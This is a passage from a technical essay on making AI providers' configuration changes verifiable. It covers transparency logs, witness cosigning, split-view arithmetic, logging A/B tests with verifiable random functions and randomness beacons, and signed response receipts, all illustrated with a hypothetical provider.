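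A configuration log is small enough to avoid this difficulty. If the customer has the eight leaf hashes behind her checkpoint, she can compute the root of the first seven herself. That root won't match the auditor's, and the hashes together with the two signed checkpoints prove to anyone that Lindholt signed conflicting histories.

### Gossip between browsers and websites

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints and related evidence among the people and programs that use a log. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposes three forms of it for Certificate Transparency. In the first, a browser keeps the certificates and signed timestamps it received from a website and sends them back to the same site on a later visit. If someone intercepted the first connection, the interception will probably have ended by some later visit, and the real site can then pass the evidence to an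 auditor. In the second, browsers leave checkpoints with websites and collect those that other visitors left. In the third, a browser sends all of this evidence to an auditor that its user trusts.

Chuat and colleagues had earlier simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of users, about 2.5 million people, taking part in gossip. In their simpler protocol, browser and server exchange the largest checkpoint each has seen and request a consistency proof from the log if the sizes differ. The number of these requests equalled 8.6% of the participants' secure connections. When browser and server instead exchanged two checkpoints and the proof linking them, the figure fell to 0.006%. About 70% of participants then held a checkpoint from the past day, compared with fewer than 22% when browsers contacted the log only about certificates they hadn't seen before. With google.com as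 the only participating site, the share was still about 64%.

The simulation measured how widely recent checkpoints spread but did not measure how often gossip detected an attack. Chuat and colleagues also assumed that no participant strips out the gossip messages, although an attacker would have good reason to.

*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reported that hardly anyone had deployed gossip, and attributed this to designs that required big changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties or a blockchain. The IETF's working group had classed the proposal by Nordberg and colleagues as experimental because it wanted more experience with the protocol, and the draft has since expired.

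Privacy was a large part of the problem. A certificate's timestamp identifies the website, so a browser that asks a log whether each certificate is included reveals its user's browsing history to the log (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022, *SoK*). Checkpoints are safer to share, but a log could give one user a rare checkpoint and recognise her when it reappeared. Nordberg and colleagues therefore wanted browsers to share only recent checkpoints, and none from logs that issue them too often.

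Gossip is also easy to block. Anyone who can intercept a connection can usually block the messages that would expose the interception, and to the browser this looks like a network fault. In Chuat and colleagues' design, browsers send a warning in that case, which others must confirm for themselves.

Even a browser with good evidence against a log can't stop other people's browsers from trusting it. In the 2022 survey, Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that individual browsers can't act as auditors without help from someone such as the browser's maker. Many of the proposals they reviewed let a browser query a log privately but left open how it could privately report a missing certificate.

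### The checks that browsers use instead

Chrome at first required every certificate to appear in at least one log run by Google, so hiding a certificate would have had to involve a Google log. Chrome dropped this rule in April 2022, about a year after it began auditing a sample of timestamps (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) wrote that users who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional protection against dangerous sites, already sent Google a sample of the signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) they encountered. He proposed extending this to everyone who hadn't opted out of Safe Browsing, using a method he called more private but not perfectly private. In 2023 he confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* that Chrome does not do this auditing for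 people who have opted out. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Chris Thompson of the Chrome team told Lehmkuhl (2024) that he thought the team's privacy analysis had assumed a sample of one connection in 1,000, but that the code was the definitive source.

If Chrome samples at that rate, it is much more likely to expose mass interception than an attack on one person. An attack on someone who makes 100 connections has about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. After the DigiNotar breach, attackers intercepted the traffic of roughly 300,000 people. If all of them had used a browser with this check, a single connection from each would have produced about 300 samples.

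Browsers trust the log operators for everything outside the sample. Sachde (2024), in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*, notes that requiring timestamps from two operators forces an attacker to corrupt both, but that collusion gets easier as more operators join. Sachde adds that misconduct involving the log of WoSign, a certificate authority, was discovered only a year after the log had issued the timestamp in question.

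An AI provider couldn't copy Chrome's check directly. Many of the logs Chrome checks are run by organisations other than Google, which writes the browser. Lindholt both writes the chat app and runs the log, so if the app did the audit, Lindholt's own software would be checking Lindholt. Customers could gossip outside the app by posting the log's size and root on a forum, which takes one line of text. Privacy would be less of an obstacle, because a widely shared checkpoint reveals little more than that they use Lindholt. But a split view is designed so that nobody sees a reason to compare checkpoints, and few customers would compare them every week without a reason.

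### How a witness signs

Witnesses routinely make this comparison before anyone relies on a checkpoint. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed CoSi (collective signing) in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. In CoSi, a diverse group of witnesses validates and publicly records every statement by an authority before any client accepts it. The witnesses combine their signatures by passing them along a tree of connections. In a prototype test, more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds.

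Meiklejohn and colleagues removed the cooperation between witnesses in their 2020 design. Each witness signs alone, and each client decides how many signatures it needs and from whom. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for public witnesses, works in much the same way. For Lindholt's log, the exchange would go like this:

1. Lindholt signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness, along with the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed and a consistency proof between the two.
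2. The witness checks Lindholt's signature and compares the stated size with its own record.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, the roots must be equal too.
4. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one and returns its own signature with the current time.

Once a witness has signed the customers' checkpoint for size 7, it will refuse to sign the auditor's, which has the same size but a different root. Lindholt also can't get the witness to sign the auditor's checkpoint for size 8, because no valid consistency proof connects it to the customers' checkpoint for size 7. Lindholt's signature is on each attempt, and the specification lets a witness keep failed requests as possible proof of misconduct.

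The witness has to do the comparison and the saving in step 4 as one atomic operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave it with the older checkpoint on file after it had signed the newer one, and Lindholt could then get it to sign a different continuation of the older checkpoint.

In the 2020 design, clients collect checkpoints from the witnesses. Under the newer specification, the log normally collects the witnesses' signatures and distributes them with its checkpoint, so a phone can check them offline. Neither design takes long. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated their protocol with a delay of 100 milliseconds on every message. A checkpoint reached enough witnesses in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in two of three settings, and in about 3 seconds in the other, which had few witnesses, a quarter of them dishonest. A provider that logs every change before serving it could wait that long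 even for an emergency fix.

### How many dishonest witnesses a policy tolerates

Suppose a client accepts a checkpoint when at least k of n witnesses have signed it, and f of the witnesses are dishonest. In a split view, an honest witness signs only one of the two histories, while a dishonest one can sign both, so the two histories can collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures in total. Lindholt needs k signatures for each history, so the attack fails whenever 2k > n + f. The policy therefore tolerates up to 2k − n − 1 dishonest witnesses.

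Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. Clients then have n − f signatures to draw on, so the log keeps working only if f is no more than n − k. With eight witnesses, the two limits pull in opposite directions:

| Signatures required (of 8) | Dishonest witnesses tolerated without a split view | Refusing witnesses tolerated without a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
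| 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 |

Under the 6-out-of-8 rule, if three witnesses collude with Lindholt, the two histories can get at most 11 signatures in total, one short of the 12 they need. If four collude, Lindholt could show each history to a different pair of the four honest witnesses, and each history would get 4 + 2 = 6 signatures.

Niels Möller worked out the same limit on Sigsum's mailing list. He showed that k must exceed two thirds of n for a policy to resist split views with only k honest witnesses, and that any redundancy requires at least four witnesses. When another participant suggested accepting a simple majority, 8 of 15 signatures, Möller replied that a dishonest log would need only one compromised witness. The log could show each history to a different set of seven honest witnesses and get the eighth signature from the compromised one both times.

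He still considered this a reasonable starting point. The 15 witnesses were identical devices, and the easiest attack on them was probably a malicious software update, which could compromise all of them at once. No choice of k protects against that, so what matters in the formula is how many witnesses fail independently.

The auditor can also require more signatures than customers do. If customers accept 5 of 8 and the auditor requires 7, a split view needs 12 signatures in total, so the log is safe with up to three dishonest witnesses instead of one. This is practical because the auditor can wait a day for a slow witness, whereas a phone checking an answer can't.

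This arithmetic assumes that everyone chooses witnesses from the same list. If customers and the auditor trusted separate groups of witnesses, Lindholt could show each group a different history even if every witness were honest. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove their protection only for people who use the same set of witnesses, and require one of those people to act as a mirror, keeping a full copy of the entries.

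If up to a third of the witnesses are dishonest, as in a group of four with one dishonest member and three signatures required, the honest ones have to be online all the time. Lindholt's servers would wait for a cosigned checkpoint before loading a new configuration, so its rule for log outages would have to cover witness outages too.

### Public witness networks

Sigsum builds witness signatures into its log. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* gives an example policy that accepts any two of three witnesses, with the stated aim of reasonable reliability. By the formula, that policy still works if one witness is unavailable, but 2k − n − 1 is zero, so a dishonest log operator needs only one colluding witness to present a split view.

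Google's TrustFabric team first tried a wider network with software called OmniWitness, which followed logs including those for Go packages, Android and Linux firmware. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the volunteers who ran it had trouble keeping the software and its list of logs up to date. The team then built the ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that custodians plug in, and placed 15 around the world. The devices have different custodians, but the team acknowledges that the whole network rests on the team's reputation, and it wants independent witnesses to join.

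In the first half of 2026, most of the newer witnesses were still for testing. transparency.dev listed staging witnesses and said a production witness was in preparation. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, offered testing and staging witnesses and promised to support the testing witness through 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service is fairly likely to hit bugs and that outages don't page anyone.

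These witnesses take their lists of logs from witness-network.org, so Lindholt could apply there once instead of negotiating with each of them. The protocol also suits a configuration log, because its designers wanted witnesses to serve large numbers of rarely active logs. Running the log needn't take much software. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add a transparency log to a small service that looks up encryption keys.

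### What a witness never checks

A witness handles hashes and never reads the entries. transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't tell whether the logged firmware is legitimate. Every witness will therefore sign a log that contains a false entry or omits a change. Witnesses do prevent a provider from showing customers one log and the auditor another, so a provider that wants to hide a change has to hide it from everyone, including the customers who requested it.

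transparency.dev's guide warns that people often carry out some of the checks a log needs and then assume that they have verified it. A long row of witness signatures makes that mistake easier, because it says nothing about the one check for which someone has to read the entries.

The signatures don't even show that the entries are available. A consistency proof contains only hashes, so Lindholt could obtain signatures on a checkpoint and never publish the entry it covers. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification for the signature format, lets a cosigner also state, for example, that it has copied the log up to the size it signed. A witness that promised this would solve the problem, and a log as small as Lindholt's would be easy to copy.

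The format also affects where Lindholt can put the root of its verifiable map. A log may add extra lines to its checkpoints, but witnesses vouch only for the log's name, size and root hash, and the newer of the two signature types leaves the extra lines out of the signed text. If Lindholt put the map's root in those lines, it could show two people different map roots under valid witness signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid this in Mog, their design for a verifiable registry, by adding each new map root to a log as an entry.

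### A client that sees only old checkpoints

Lindholt can deceive the auditor without creating a second history. On June 16, when entry 7 takes effect, it can keep sending her the checkpoint for size 6, which every witness signed a week earlier. If she compares it with a customer's checkpoint for size 7, the consistency proof between them will be valid, because her log is only out of date. She will still believe the threshold is 0.70.

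A recent date on the checkpoint is useful if it comes from a witness, but not if it comes from Lindholt, who can sign the old size again with today's date. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's dated signature on a checkpoint means that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had observed. An honest witness that has signed size 7 therefore won't put a later time on size 6.

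Suppose the auditor requires signatures from six of the eight witnesses, all less than an hour old, and at most three witnesses are dishonest. Customers hold a checkpoint for size 7 that six witnesses signed by 09:29. Any six witnesses who signed the old checkpoint, for size 6, must include at least four of those six. At least one of the four is honest, and its signature on the old checkpoint can't be dated after 09:29. The auditor will therefore reject the old checkpoint from 10:30, so Lindholt can hide the new one from her for about an hour, the maximum signature age she set.

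For this to work, Lindholt has to resend its checkpoint to the witnesses every few minutes, even when nothing has changed, so that an unchanged log isn't mistaken for a stale view. The witness protocol requires a timestamp but the newer signature type doesn't, so the auditor should refuse signatures without one.

A shorter limit exposes stale checkpoints sooner but makes ordinary outages look suspicious more often. Someone who controls the auditor's connection can also block all traffic, and the auditor can't tell from expired signatures whether she is facing an attack or a broken network. Browsers would lose users if they refused to load websites during every outage, but an auditor can withhold her approval, ask again over another network or get a current checkpoint from a customer.

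The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves part of the problem open. Its final section states that a log must not be able to separate its users from the monitors who read the entries, whether by splitting the tree or by showing monitors an old version of it. It suggests that monitors may need more signatures than users do, and that some logs may be unable to collect them. Witnesses would then have to deal with monitors directly, and the designers were still discussing how.

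## A/B tests, staged rollouts and customer-specific configurations

Witnesses can make sure that everyone reads the same Lindholt log, but Lindholt doesn't give everyone the same configuration. Suppose one customer asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets a refusal, while her brother asks the same thing and gets an answer. This difference isn't evidence of cheating, because he may be in a test of a looser threshold, pay for a different plan or have reached a server that already runs next week's version.

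Everyone must see the same log, but the log may describe many variants, which are configurations that run at the same time under one product name. A provider breaks the rules if it serves a variant that isn't in the log. It commits a separate violation, called a split view, if it shows different log entries to different readers. People can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, but comparing the AI's answers can't establish either violation.

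### Experiments on chatbot users

An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) reports that technology companies run hundreds or even thousands of these tests at once. OpenAI says it regularly runs a small A/B test before updating a model in ChatGPT. Once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

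A staged rollout moves users to a new version in steps. From November 1 to 14, 2025, xAI ran what it called a "silent rollout", sending a growing share of traffic on grok.com, X and its mobile apps to preliminary builds of a new model. *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's announcement of November 17, reports that the new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the old one on live traffic, but it doesn't list the builds or the share of traffic each one received. Until that announcement, the rollout probably met Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update.

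Smaller companies also experiment, sometimes on a single line of a prompt. A US trip-planning startup using OpenAI's models told its chatbot to be enthusiastic with one group of users and expressionless with another, and gave no tone instruction for a third. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports that the test covered 282 users between November 2024 and April 2025, and that both groups with a tone instruction bought more subscriptions than the third group.

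Other differences come from rules rather than random assignment. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moved individual sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who called the switches "silent overrides". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also removed ChatGPT's automatic model router, and with it a safety feature, for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Schmalbach found that OpenAI may downgrade some API requests from priority to standard processing when a customer's traffic grows too quickly.

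No provider that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in its API responses how it routed the request, so users who compare outputs can't tell whether a difference comes from an A/B test, a routing rule or an undisclosed change.

### Logging an experiment

Lindholt wants to try a new snapshot on 5% of the chat app's accounts and a slightly stricter refusal threshold on another 1%. It logs the whole experiment as entry 9.

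| Field | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | as in entry 8 | entry 8 with snapshot 0630 | entry 8 with threshold 0.80 |
| Share of accounts | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Starts | already live | July 6, 2026, 10:00 UTC | July 6, 2026, 10:00 UTC |
| Ends | no date set | July 20 | July 20 |
| Assignment | draw from 0.05 up to 0.99 | draw below 0.05 | draw of 0.99 or more |

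The entry also lists the component hashes for each variant. The draw is a number between 0 and 1 that Lindholt computes for each account. If the test goes well, Lindholt can raise B's upper limit from 0.05 to 0.25 in a new entry, and accounts that already have the new snapshot will keep it. The end date prevents an experiment from quietly becoming permanent, because extending it past that date also requires a new entry.

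A log entry that gives a rollout percentage needs to state what it is a percentage of. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of a customer support assistant at what it calls the 5% stage, with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new one. The groups are almost equal, so 5% can't be the proportion of enrolled users who got the new version. If an entry said only "5%", readers couldn't tell whether it meant accounts, requests or people eligible for the test.

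The entry also has to say whether Lindholt assigns variants by user, conversation or message. The support assistant's test assigned them by user. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of coding agents that picked a variant at random for each new conversation and kept it when the user came back to that conversation. ChatGPT's safety router acts on single messages. The router's logic belongs in the routing field, as long as every model it can choose has an entry.

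If Lindholt ran ten independent tests with two versions each, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty tests would give more than a million. The log can't list all of these, but it can list each test and record that accounts are assigned to each independently. A reader can then work out that if two tests each have a 5% group, 0.25% of accounts are in both. These entries don't show that anyone has tested the combinations, which matters because OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes.

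Publishing an experiment could spoil it if users behave differently once they know their group. Users can learn from the log only that the test exists, so Lindholt could wait until July 20 to tell them which variant they had. Lindholt could also log a salted hash of the new snapshot's name instead of the name itself, as xAI might have wanted to do before its announcement.

### Checking who was assigned to what

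Companies usually assign users to variants by hashing an account number with the name of the experiment. Li and colleagues want the method to be fast, independent between tests and consistent when a user returns. If Lindholt published its formula, users could repeat the calculation, but anyone who knew a user's account number could look up that user's group.

A verifiable random function avoids this. IETF's *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (2023) describes it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output, and anyone with the public key can check it using a short proof. Lindholt would put its public key in entry 9 and compute:

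```
input         = "entry 9" || account number
output, proof = VRF(secret key, input)
draw          = output, scaled to a number between 0 and 1
```

A user whose draw is 0.031 belongs in variant B. Lindholt sends her the output and the proof, and her software checks them against the public key and compares the draw with the limits in the log. She learns nothing about anyone else's group. With the right kind of function, Lindholt can't give her a second valid output for the same input. Some kinds guarantee a single output only if someone trustworthy generated the keys, and IETF's *VRF* (2021), an earlier draft of the standard, prohibits their use where that isn't certain. Lindholt generates its own key, so it needs a function that guarantees a single output no matter who generated the key.

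The scheme still has a serious flaw, because Lindholt could choose the key after deciding whom to target. To put a particular journalist in the 1% group, it would generate keys until one gave her a draw of 0.99 or more, which takes about 100 attempts on average. Getting three chosen people into that group would take about a million attempts, which is still little computation. Every proof would verify, and the journalist would conclude that she had been picked by chance.

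A stronger kind of function doesn't solve this. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes an "unbiasable" function, whose outputs on uniformly chosen inputs can't be skewed even by someone who controls some of the keys and withholds some results. But account numbers aren't chosen uniformly, and Lindholt knows them before it picks the key.

The solution is to add a random value that nobody knows until Lindholt has settled everything else. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) uses a similar method to choose which devices help train a shared model: each device applies its own key to randomness taken from a blockchain. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a randomness beacon, a network of independent organisations that jointly publishes a new value every three seconds.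 In their protocol, the owner of a private dataset registers hashes of all its items, and a beacon value published afterwards selects the items the owner must reveal.

For Lindholt, entry 9 would name the beacon value due at 10:00 on July 6 and appear in the log by 09:50, with dated witness signatures to prove it. The beacon value then becomes part of the input. Lindholt can no longer search for a convenient key, because it can't calculate anyone's draw until 10:00, when the key, the limits and the configurations are already fixed.

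Lindholt could still cancel the test and start another if the journalist's draw put her in variant A. After 100 tests, it would have a 63% chance of getting her into a 1% group at least once. Karamuk and colleagues deal with this by allowing one registration under each agreed name and treating an abandoned draw as a failed audit. Lindholt's log would contain every cancelled test, so monitors could count them, and a rule could require Lindholt to reuse the first beacon value if it restarted a test.

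If a large company ran 1,000 independent tests, each with a 1% group, the journalist would be in about ten of those groups by chance, so the company wouldn't need to cancel anything. Lindholt could pick one of those groups after the draw and change what it received. Any change to a variant during a test must therefore trigger a new draw.

If Lindholt knows the beacon value when someone signs up, it can choose an account number that gives the draw it wants. Using the first beacon value published after the sign-up prevents this.

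### How many requests it takes to find a variant

An outsider can also look for variants by sending many requests and examining the responses. If a variant serves a share p of traffic, the chance that n independent requests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a variant with 5% of traffic, 59 requests give a chance of 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, of reaching it at least once.

| Variant's share of traffic | Independent requests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
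|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of requests needed is roughly 3 divided by the variant's share. The requests must be independent, but a returning user normally keeps the same variant, so 59 questions from one account count as a single observation. Testers would need 59 accounts, or 299 for the rarer variant. At $20 a month each, 299 accounts would cost $5,980 a month. The accounts must also be eligible, because those created in Germany will never receive a variant served only in Brazil. Lindholt might recognise a batch of new accounts that all ask the same question and exclude them from the test. Testers also need a way to tell the variants apart, such as a record sent with each answer or statistical tests on the text.

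Sampling can cast doubt on a stated rollout share as well as reveal a variant. In spring 2026 Anthropic's pricing page stopped including Claude Code in the Pro plan, and Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, described this as a test on about 2% of new signups. The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reports that the support pages had changed as well. Willison doubted the figure because everyone he spoke to saw the new prices and the Internet Archive had saved a copy. If only 2% of visitors saw them, the chance that five randomly chosen visitors all would is about three in a billion. But Willison's contacts weren't a random sample, and the 2% may have referred to people who lost access, not people who saw the page. The case concerned what a subscription included, not how the model behaved, but outsiders would have the same trouble checking a log entry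 that gave only "2%".

These methods fail for a variant aimed at one person, because other people's requests never reach it. If Lindholt had ten million users and researchers recruited volunteers among them at random, they would need 9.5 million volunteers for a 95% chance of including the target. Even then, that person's answers would be the only evidence. Apple's Private Cloud Compute instead tries to prevent anyone from steering a chosen user's request to a chosen server.

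### Business customers with private prompts

Lindholt also builds configurations for companies. A bank's version might have a private system prompt, its own tools and a threshold set by contract. The bank has good reasons to keep the prompt secret, and Lindholt may not want competitors to know that the bank is a customer.

Salted hashes protect the contents of the bank's entry, and the bank can hold the salts and check the entry itself. Hiding the bank's name is harder. If the keys in Lindholt's verifiable map included customers' names, an outsider could hash a list of companies and see which positions were occupied. Lindholt would therefore have to hide the positions with a secret key, as CONIKS does. The IETF's standard mentions this as a use for verifiable random functions.

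The bank can then detect a change in its own entry, but the people who use its chatbot can't read that entry, and the bank may have asked for a setting that harms them. Lindholt could also use hidden entries to conceal a configuration it doesn't want to defend.

An auditor could open a random sample of customer entries, chosen by the beacon. Suppose Lindholt has 1,000 customer entries, and ten lack a safety classifier that its public policy promises. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an auditor who opens 10% of the entries has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. With fifty bad entries the chance is above 99%, and with one it is 10%. An entry that Lindholt can't or won't open counts as a failure. If Lindholt could secretly repeat the draw four more times and keep the result that suited it best, the chance of catching any of the ten entries would fall from 65% to 12%.

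The method only covers what Lindholt has committed to, so a customer configuration that never entered the log can't appear in the sample. Karamuk and colleagues leave it to other procedures to establish that the set is complete. Customers can help with this. If the bank's contract promises a log entry, the bank will notice when it is missing.

### Legal restrictions, trusted access and secret orders

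A regional legal restriction fits the scheme easily. If a country prohibits chatbots from recommending candidates before an election, Lindholt can log a variant for that country with the changed prompt, the law it is following and the dates. The scope has to specify whether "country" means where the user is, where she is billed or where the server is, because these can differ. Schmalbach notes that Google warns Vertex AI customers that they can't control which region processes a request sent to its global endpoint.

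A trusted-access programme is harder because it weakens safeguards. Lindholt might let vetted chemists use a variant with a refusal threshold of 0.95, so that they can ask about toxic reactions. Members are approved rather than chosen at random, so auditors can't check the assignment against a random draw. The log entry should state the admission criteria, the relaxed safeguards and the number of members, and Lindholt should add a new entry whenever that number passes a published limit. Salted hashes can hide the members' names, and an auditor can open a random sample to check that those members met the criteria. This would probably miss a single favoured customer admitted without vetting, but it would catch hundreds.

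Attackers can learn from the published entry that accounts with weaker safeguards exist and are worth stealing. Lindholt would have to tell prospective members that much anyway. It can omit from the entry any details that would help an attacker, such as the exact threshold, and give those to the auditor.

Government orders are the hardest case, especially when they ban disclosure. An order might require Lindholt to add a line to the prompt for one suspect's account so that the chatbot gets him to talk about a subject. Lindholt could log a salted hash and withhold the scope and opening date. The suspect wouldn't learn that the entry was about him, but everyone would learn that Lindholt was running a secret variant. To hide that too, Lindholt could add a fixed number of hidden entries every week, most of them empty. A court or a cleared auditor could hold the salts and count the real entries,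 but the public would have to trust that count.

If the order prohibits any entry at all, Lindholt has to break either the order or the rule. To prepare, it could state at the start of the log that the log omits configurations the law forbids it to disclose. That would be honest, but the absence of an entry could then never rule out a secret order. Lindholt could instead build servers that refuse any configuration without an entry. Obeying the order would then require changing the servers' software, and the government would need a law that let it demand that too.

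## Receipts and proofs that tie a response to a log entry

On July 8, 2026, while the experiment in entry 9 is running, a customer asks Lindholt's chatbot about garden chemicals and gets a refusal. The refusal classifier scored her question 0.82. Variants A and B refuse at 0.85 and variant C refuses at 0.80, so only C should have refused. The log describes all three variants correctly, and her random draw shows which one Lindholt should have used. But nothing connects the refusal to a particular variant, so if she complains, Lindholt can name whichever one suits it.

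A receipt is a signed statement that the provider would send with each response. It would identify the log entry for the configuration that the provider claims to have used.

### The fields of a receipt

The customer's receipt might contain the following, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request hash | 3c1e, over her question and a random number chosen by her software |
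| Response hash | b870, over the text of the refusal |
| Log entry | 9, variant C |
| Model used | none, because the classifier refused |
| Checkpoint | size 9, root e45d |
| Time | July 8, 2026, 16:20:05 UTC |
| Signature | Lindholt's, over all of the fields above |

The two hashes keep anyone from attaching the receipt to a different exchange. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed object of this kind to the responses of existing APIs and recommends including the random number. Like the salts in log entries, the random number keeps outsiders from guessing a short question from its hash, and it lets the user's software notice if Lindholt sends an old receipt again.

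If the receipt gave an entry number without a checkpoint, Lindholt could sign "entry 10" today and decide tomorrow what to write in it. The checkpoint fixes the text of entry 9. The receipt also needs a field for the model because a log entry holds only the routing rule. Since entry 5, Lindholt has sent short questions to a smaller model, and only the receipt can record which model the router picked for this response.

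The entry number should come from the server that handled the request. If another machine copied it from a settings file, Lindholt would issue wrong receipts during every rollout, even if it were honest, because some servers would still be running the old configuration.

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, as the model writes it. Guan links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request. Leaving out some labels, the calculation is:

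```
chain 0 = SHA-256(request hash)
chain i = SHA-256(chain i-1 || SHA-256(i || piece i))
```

The last value is the response hash, and it changes if anyone drops, adds or reorders a piece. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so a customer whose connection breaks still has proof of the part that arrived.

All the fields together take up about 200 bytes. The customer's software also needs an inclusion proof, but only once for each entry.

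### How a customer checks one

Most of the checks repeat steps that the log already requires:

1. She hashes her question and the response, and compares the results with the receipt.
2. She checks Lindholt's signature with a public key that she already trusts.
3. She checks that enough witnesses have signed the checkpoint.
4. She fetches entry 9 and its inclusion proof. In a log of nine entries the proof is a single hash, N1-8, because the root is SHA-256(0x01 || N1-8 || L9).
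5. She reads entry 9 and confirms that it covers the chat app, her region and the time on the receipt, and that her draw belongs in variant C.

The second step depends on where the key comes from. Guan points out that a working key at some company's web address is no reason to trust that company. Lindholt could publish its receipt key in the log, where everyone would see the same key. The fifth step needs to be checked again against a later checkpoint, which will reveal whether Lindholt replaced entry 9 a minute before her question and named it anyway.

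Lindholt could also issue receipts only for the answers it is willing to account for. In Guan's protocol, a customer can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't supply one must return an error instead of an unsigned answer. A bank's software could enforce this by rejecting unsigned answers, much as a browser rejects a certificate without a log's timestamp. People who use Lindholt's own app would depend on Lindholt to enforce the requirement.

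### What a signature settles

The receipt lets the customer show in September that Lindholt attributed her refusal to variant C in July, and Lindholt can't plausibly deny it. *VCT* (Xing, Li et al., 2026) describes lawsuits where such evidence would matter. In *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records to show that a chatbot's output had contributed to harm. Courts have to judge these records by traditional means, such as seizing devices or assuming that nobody has altered the company's logs.

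Some contradictions between receipts would be evidence against Lindholt without further investigation. For example, Lindholt might sign two receipts that attribute the same exchange to different entries, or that put one account in two variants of a test that assigns variants by account. Two receipts with checkpoints of the same size but different roots would prove a split view. Because receipts include checkpoints, customers would have them on file to compare if a dispute arose.

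None of this shows that variant C produced the refusal. If Lindholt had set the classifier to 0.60 that afternoon, it could have signed the same receipt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Receipts do make cheating riskier, because a dishonest provider would have to sign a false statement with every answer, and one leaked server record could then prove thousands of them false.

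### Three designs

Guan, Schmalbach, who proposed route receipts, and Xing and colleagues each cover part of what Lindholt's receipt needs.

| | Guan | Schmalbach | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | hashes of one request and its full response | no signature in version 0.1 | one hash for all of a user's conversations |
| Who signs | the provider or a gateway | nobody | the user and the server |
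| What it records about the configuration | nothing in the published example | model version, service tier, tools, fallbacks, safety interventions | model name and settings such as temperature |
| Intermediaries | each signs for the changes it makes | an optional, unsigned list | none |
| Measured cost | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to verify | no measurements | 0.3 to 7 ms per update |

Guan's signature binds the provider to a response but not to a configuration. A route receipt records much of the configuration but includes no hash of the request or response, so anyone could edit it or attach it to another answer. The receipt can still help when everyone is honest. In Schmalbach's fictional example, a legal software company finds that a contract summary left out an exception. The receipt shows that the model alias moved from the March version the company tested to an April version, and the engineers can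 rule out a fallback to another model.

Xing and colleagues assume that users might cheat too, for example by leaving out the earlier messages that led the model to a bad answer, so each record in their design includes the hash of the one before it. Edited questions and regenerated answers start new branches, and a Merkle tree condenses all the branches and conversations into one root that both sides sign. If the server shows a user's phone and laptop conflicting histories, the two signed roots are evidence against the server. Lindholt could add a log entry number to each record's model settings.

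Guan's treatment of intermediaries is the most useful part of the comparison, because many customers reach a model through a reseller or a gateway (a service that passes requests on to models). Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues, who found 17 unofficial services, mentioned in 187 research papers, that claimed to offer access to official models. Nearly 46% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity. A reseller that substituted an answer couldn't produce Lindholt's signature over that answer and the customer's question.

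Honest gateways also change requests, for instance by adding a tracking number or a safety instruction. In Guan's design, a gateway signs the hash of the request before and after its change, and the chain of hashes must lead from what the customer sent to what the provider received. The customer chooses which parts of the request the hash covers and can list parts that must be absent, so that a gateway can't quietly add them. The customer has to decide which gateways to trust, and a gateway's own prompt belongs in the gateway's log, since Lindholt has no control over it.

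The measured overhead is tiny next to the seconds a model takes to write an answer, but the measurements come from small prototypes. Guan tested a simulated model on one machine, and Xing and colleagues left out network and storage delays. Their 7 ms figure is for an account with 100 conversations, and merging changes from several devices took about 18.5 ms.

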